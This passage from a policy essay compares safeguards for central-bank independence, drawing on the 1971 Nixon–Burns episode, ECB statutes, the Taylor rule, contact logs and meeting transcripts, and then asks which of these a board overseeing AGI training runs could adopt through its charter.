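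Euro-area governments also share the power to appoint the ECB's governing council. The leaders of the member states choose the executive board by qualified majority, after consulting the European Parliament and the governing council. Each euro country chooses the governor of its own central bank, for a term of at least five years. Under the voting rules for a large euro area, the national governors share 15 votes on the council and the executive board has six, so no government can pick more than a small part of the council.

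The Fed already had a weaker form of this protection. In the autumn of 1971 Burns was still Nixon's only appointee on the FOMC, yet the committee voted unanimously to ease that December. Because appointments were divided, Nixon could not fill the committee with supporters, but he only needed to influence its chairman, whom he had chosen with the Senate's consent.

A threat of dismissal also carries less weight if the person making it can't start the process. Only the EU's Court of Justice can remove an ECB executive board member, for serious misconduct or inability to do the job, and only the ECB's governing council or executive board can ask it to. In the case of Fed governor Lisa Cook, Trump made the accusation and appointed the people who were to hear it.

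### The chair's control of the agenda

Burns used procedure to get much of what he wanted. At his first meeting he described a consensus that two members said did not exist. In December 1971 he cut the discount rate four days before the FOMC met.

Alfred Hayes suggested the remedy at that meeting when he said the members should have been able to discuss the cut first. The ECB's statute comes close to requiring this, because the governing council decides all the key interest rates and adopts the rules of procedure, and the whole executive board prepares the meetings. The FOMC controlled only the funds rate, so Burns could use a discount rate cut to influence its decision.

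If the FOMC had set both the discount rate and the federal funds rate, Burns would have had to argue for the December discount rate cut in front of Hayes before announcing it. The committee might well have agreed, since its doubtful members voted for easier money anyway. But Burns could not have used the cut to put them "on notice," and waiting for the discussion would have delayed it by only four days.

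The FOMC already had some protection against its chairman, because it elects its own chair and any three members can call a meeting. These powers have had little effect, since by tradition the committee elects the chairman of the Board as its chair and members seldom challenge him openly. The Reserve Banks' own economists were probably more useful, because they let a Bank president such as Hayes judge the economy without relying on the Board's staff.

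### Deciding by rule

Abrams thinks the Burns case shows that the Fed had too much freedom in setting policy. He recommends an explicit rule that targets inflation alone or a mix of inflation and either output or unemployment. Monetary policy, he writes, is "too important to be left to the discretion of central bankers," who may make mistakes or let politicians manipulate them.

The Taylor rule, which the economist John Taylor published in 1993, shows what such a rule might have required. In percentages, it is:

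interest rate = π + 2 + ½ × (π – 2) + ½ × *y*

Here π is inflation and *y* is how far output is above its normal level. The calculation for December 1971 assumes that each percentage point of unemployment above its normal rate puts output two percent below normal. Unemployment was about 6 percent. Economists disagreed about the normal rate, so the table uses both 4 and 5 percent. Inflation in 1971 was 4.3 percent as a yearly average and 3.3 percent by Abrams's measure.

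| Inflation | Normal unemployment | Output compared with normal | Interest rate under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 5 | –2 | 6.45 |
| 4.3 | 4 | –4 | 5.45 |
| 3.3 | 5 | –2 | 4.95 |
| 3.3 | 4 | –4 | 3.95 |

The actual federal funds rate was 4.05 percent on 1 January 1972 and 3.43 percent in mid-February. Only the last row would have justified the January rate, and none would have justified February's. A published rule would therefore have let outsiders see the gap at once and made the easing much harder to defend.

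The rule still leaves room for pressure, because its result varies by 2.5 points depending on the figures used. Nixon's price freeze directly lowered one of those figures. Even without disputing the rule, a president can dispute the normal rate of unemployment or appoint people who hold a convenient view of it. A rule can also be wrong in an unforeseen crisis, so somebody must have the power to depart from it.

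Narrow prohibitions work better. Article 21 of the ECB's statute forbids the bank from lending to governments or buying bonds directly from them. A finance minister gains nothing by asking for such a loan, because nobody at the bank can lawfully grant it.

### Logs of contacts

A National Archives employee assigned to the White House keeps the president's daily diary, which recorded Nixon's contacts with Burns at the time. Drechsel later used the diary to count 34 contacts in the second half of 1971, but researchers couldn't read it until the government released it, long after the 1972 election.

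If the White House had published the log of Nixon's contacts with Burns every month, Congress would have known by January 1972 that the two were in touch more than once a week. Members could have asked Burns about it when he testified in February. The prospect of such questions might have made both men more careful, so a log can help prevent pressure if it is published quickly. Nixon could still have sent messages through Shultz, unless the log also covered his aides.

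Fed chairmen now publish their calendars. Janet Yellen's calendar for October 2017 lists a meeting with Trump, and the Fed issued a statement after Powell met Trump and the Treasury secretary in November 2019, as Senator Van Hollen's office pointed out when it asked Warsh to disclose his own contacts. Warsh's calendars don't mention Trump, which shows that the practice depends on the chairman. Calendars are also much less detailed than the president's diary, according to Drechsel, and omit the president's contacts with other Fed officials. In his data, 16 of the contacts were with presidents of the New York Reserve Bank.

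White House records have become a less certain safeguard. For about 200 years presidents could do as they liked with their papers. Nixon could have kept or destroyed the evidence about Burns if Congress had not passed a special law to preserve his tapes and papers. The Presidential Records Act of 1978 made later presidents' records public property. In April 2026 the Justice Department declared the act unconstitutional and said Trump need not comply.

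In May a federal judge, John Bates, ordered most White House staff to keep obeying the Presidential Records Act, according to CBS News' *Judge orders White House staff to comply with presidential records law*. His order did not cover Trump or Vice President JD Vance. He thought the records most at risk were those on personal devices, those the president or vice president creates himself, and those the president discards, according to Law & Crime's *Judge blocks trump admin from completely disregarding Presidential Records Act*. A president who calls the Fed chairman on his own mobile phone and takes notes could leave such records.

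The administration appealed, arguing in part that the duty to keep records could discourage advisers from speaking honestly to the president (KJZZ, *Do Americans own the president's papers?*, 2026). On 16 October, three appeal judges pressed its lawyer about the limits of the president's authority over his papers (Foretek, *DC Circ. Questions Trump Records Ownership Claim*, 2026).

The worry that keeping records of meetings would make people less candid is reasonable, and the Nixon tapes don't refute it. Nixon's visitors spoke freely because almost none knew about the recorders. A log of names and times should do less harm than a recording, since it leaves out what people said.

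### Votes, minutes and transcripts

The public learned little from the Fed's own records until years later. The Fed published an account of its November and December 1971 decisions on 7 February 1972, but it kept the detailed memoranda closed for about five years. Burns's remarks to the committee became available around the start of 1977, after two presidential elections. Abrams published his transcripts of the Nixon tapes in 2006, and Burns's diary became public in 2008.

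Under Powell the Fed announced each decision and any dissents on the same day, published minutes three weeks later and released full transcripts after about five years. On that timetable, the public would have learned in early January 1972 that some members had serious doubts about the December easing. Journalists and Congress could have asked about those doubts ten months before the election.

It is hard to say whether same-day announcements would have changed policy. Members cast 20 dissents in favour of tighter money before the election, but the Fed eased anyway. The December vote was also unanimous, so announcing it the same day would have suggested more agreement than there was in the meeting.

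Publication can also make members less willing to disagree. In 2008 Ellen Meade and the political scientist David Stasavage compared FOMC meetings before and after 1993, when members learned that the Fed would publish transcripts of what they said. They found that members were less likely to voice disagreement with the chairman's interest rate proposal after the change. Publishing transcripts exposes a chairman's reasoning, but it may also weaken his colleagues' check on him.

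The ECB's statute makes the proceedings of its governing council confidential, although the council may publish the outcome. Secrecy makes it harder for a government to punish its national governor for a vote. The FOMC lacked this protection in 1971, since Shultz knew the result of the December vote by Christmas Eve.

Revealing pressure can also worsen inflation if the central bank gives in anyway. Drechsel found a larger rise in prices when he required, in his analysis, that the pressure appear in newspapers, probably because readers came to expect inflation. Disclosure helps most when it comes early enough to make a president hold back or a chairman refuse.

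### Emergencies and accountability

Strict limits on contact would have done harm in August 1971, when the government had to decide quickly what to do about gold. Burns was the only person at Camp David who argued against closing the gold window, and a ban on meetings between the president and the chairman would have kept him out. The 2021 Justice Department policy lets officials discuss urgent national security matters first and notify the responsible offices as soon as they can. The Fed could use the same exception, although a president who wants to avoid the rule could claim that many matters are urgent.

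Stronger protection also makes mistakes harder to correct. Congress can change the Federal Reserve Act with an ordinary law, while every EU member state would have to ratify a change to Article 130. The ECB must report each year to the European Parliament and governments, but neither can tell it to change course. Under Ford and Carter, the Fed kept money loose partly because of its own beliefs, and more independence would not have changed those.

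Since 1967, Canada's finance minister has been able to overrule the Bank of Canada, but only through a specific written directive that the government must publish. No minister has ever used this power. Under such a law, Nixon could have ordered easier money in 1971, but he would have had to sign the order and defend it during the campaign. He could still have asked Burns for the same thing privately, but Burns could have asked him to put it in writing.

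### What an AGI board could adopt

A company can write many of these safeguards into its charter or bylaws. A charter can bind the board, the staff and the chief executive, who is the most likely source of pressure at OpenAI or Anthropic, but it can't bind the U.S. president.

| Safeguard | What a charter could do | What would need a statute |
|---|---|---|
| Contact limits | Make members report private talks with the chief executive or officials to the whole board | Restrict whom officials may call |
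| Contact log | Publish the names, dates and lengths of members' contacts | Make the White House keep and release its side |
| Ban on instructions | Forbid members to take them | Forbid officials to give them |
| Terms | Set a single term and bar members from related jobs afterwards | Protect members of a government board from removal |
| Appointments | Give seats to several outside bodies | Give Congress or the courts a share |
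| Agenda and staff | Let a few members force a vote, and give the board its own testers | Guarantee a government board's access to models |
| Advance rule | Stop a training run after a specified test result | Apply the same rule to every developer |

The advance rule would have mattered most in the hypothetical case of the nine-member board, where the president gained six weeks because training continued while the chair postponed the vote. If a bad test result had automatically stopped training until five members voted to restart it, postponing the vote would have prolonged the halt. The president could still have pressed the staff to judge the result less severely, much as a president might argue about the normal rate of unemployment.

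The Constitution would limit what statutes can do. The Supreme Court has held that the president has exclusive authority over federal prosecutions, and *Trump v. Slaughter* gave him wide power to remove officials. Courts might therefore strike down a law that barred him from discussing a training run with a government board. The president could not remove the members of a private board, but that board would depend on its company to leave the charter unchanged.

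Disclosure would be a weaker safeguard at an AGI board than at the Fed, because more would have to stay secret. An interest rate decision is public within hours, but published minutes about a dangerous model could reveal to rivals what it can do or how far a project has got. The Justice Department's 2021 policy on White House contacts exempts National Security Council staff from its limits on discussing foreign relations and national security, as long as they keep the responsible offices informed. A similar exemption could cover almost any conversation about AGI, because officials could describe it as a national security matter.

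The board could still publish a log of the talks without their subjects, and give the full minutes to a few outsiders with security clearance, such as members of a congressional committee. The minutes would have to reach them within weeks to be of use before the run ended. The public would have to trust these outsiders' judgement, and a president could try to influence them too.

Congress might also struggle to get the government's records of these conversations. In August 2026 the Justice Department issued an opinion that executive privilege, the president's power to withhold information from Congress and the courts, can cover confidential talks with private advisers about official decisions, according to Truthout's *DOJ Expands Executive Privilege to Include Trump’s Talks With Private Citizens* (2026). The opinion does not bind courts, but a president could cite it to refuse a request for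 records of his calls to an AI company's trustee. A charter that required the trustee to report the call to the rest of the board would not depend on defeating that claim.
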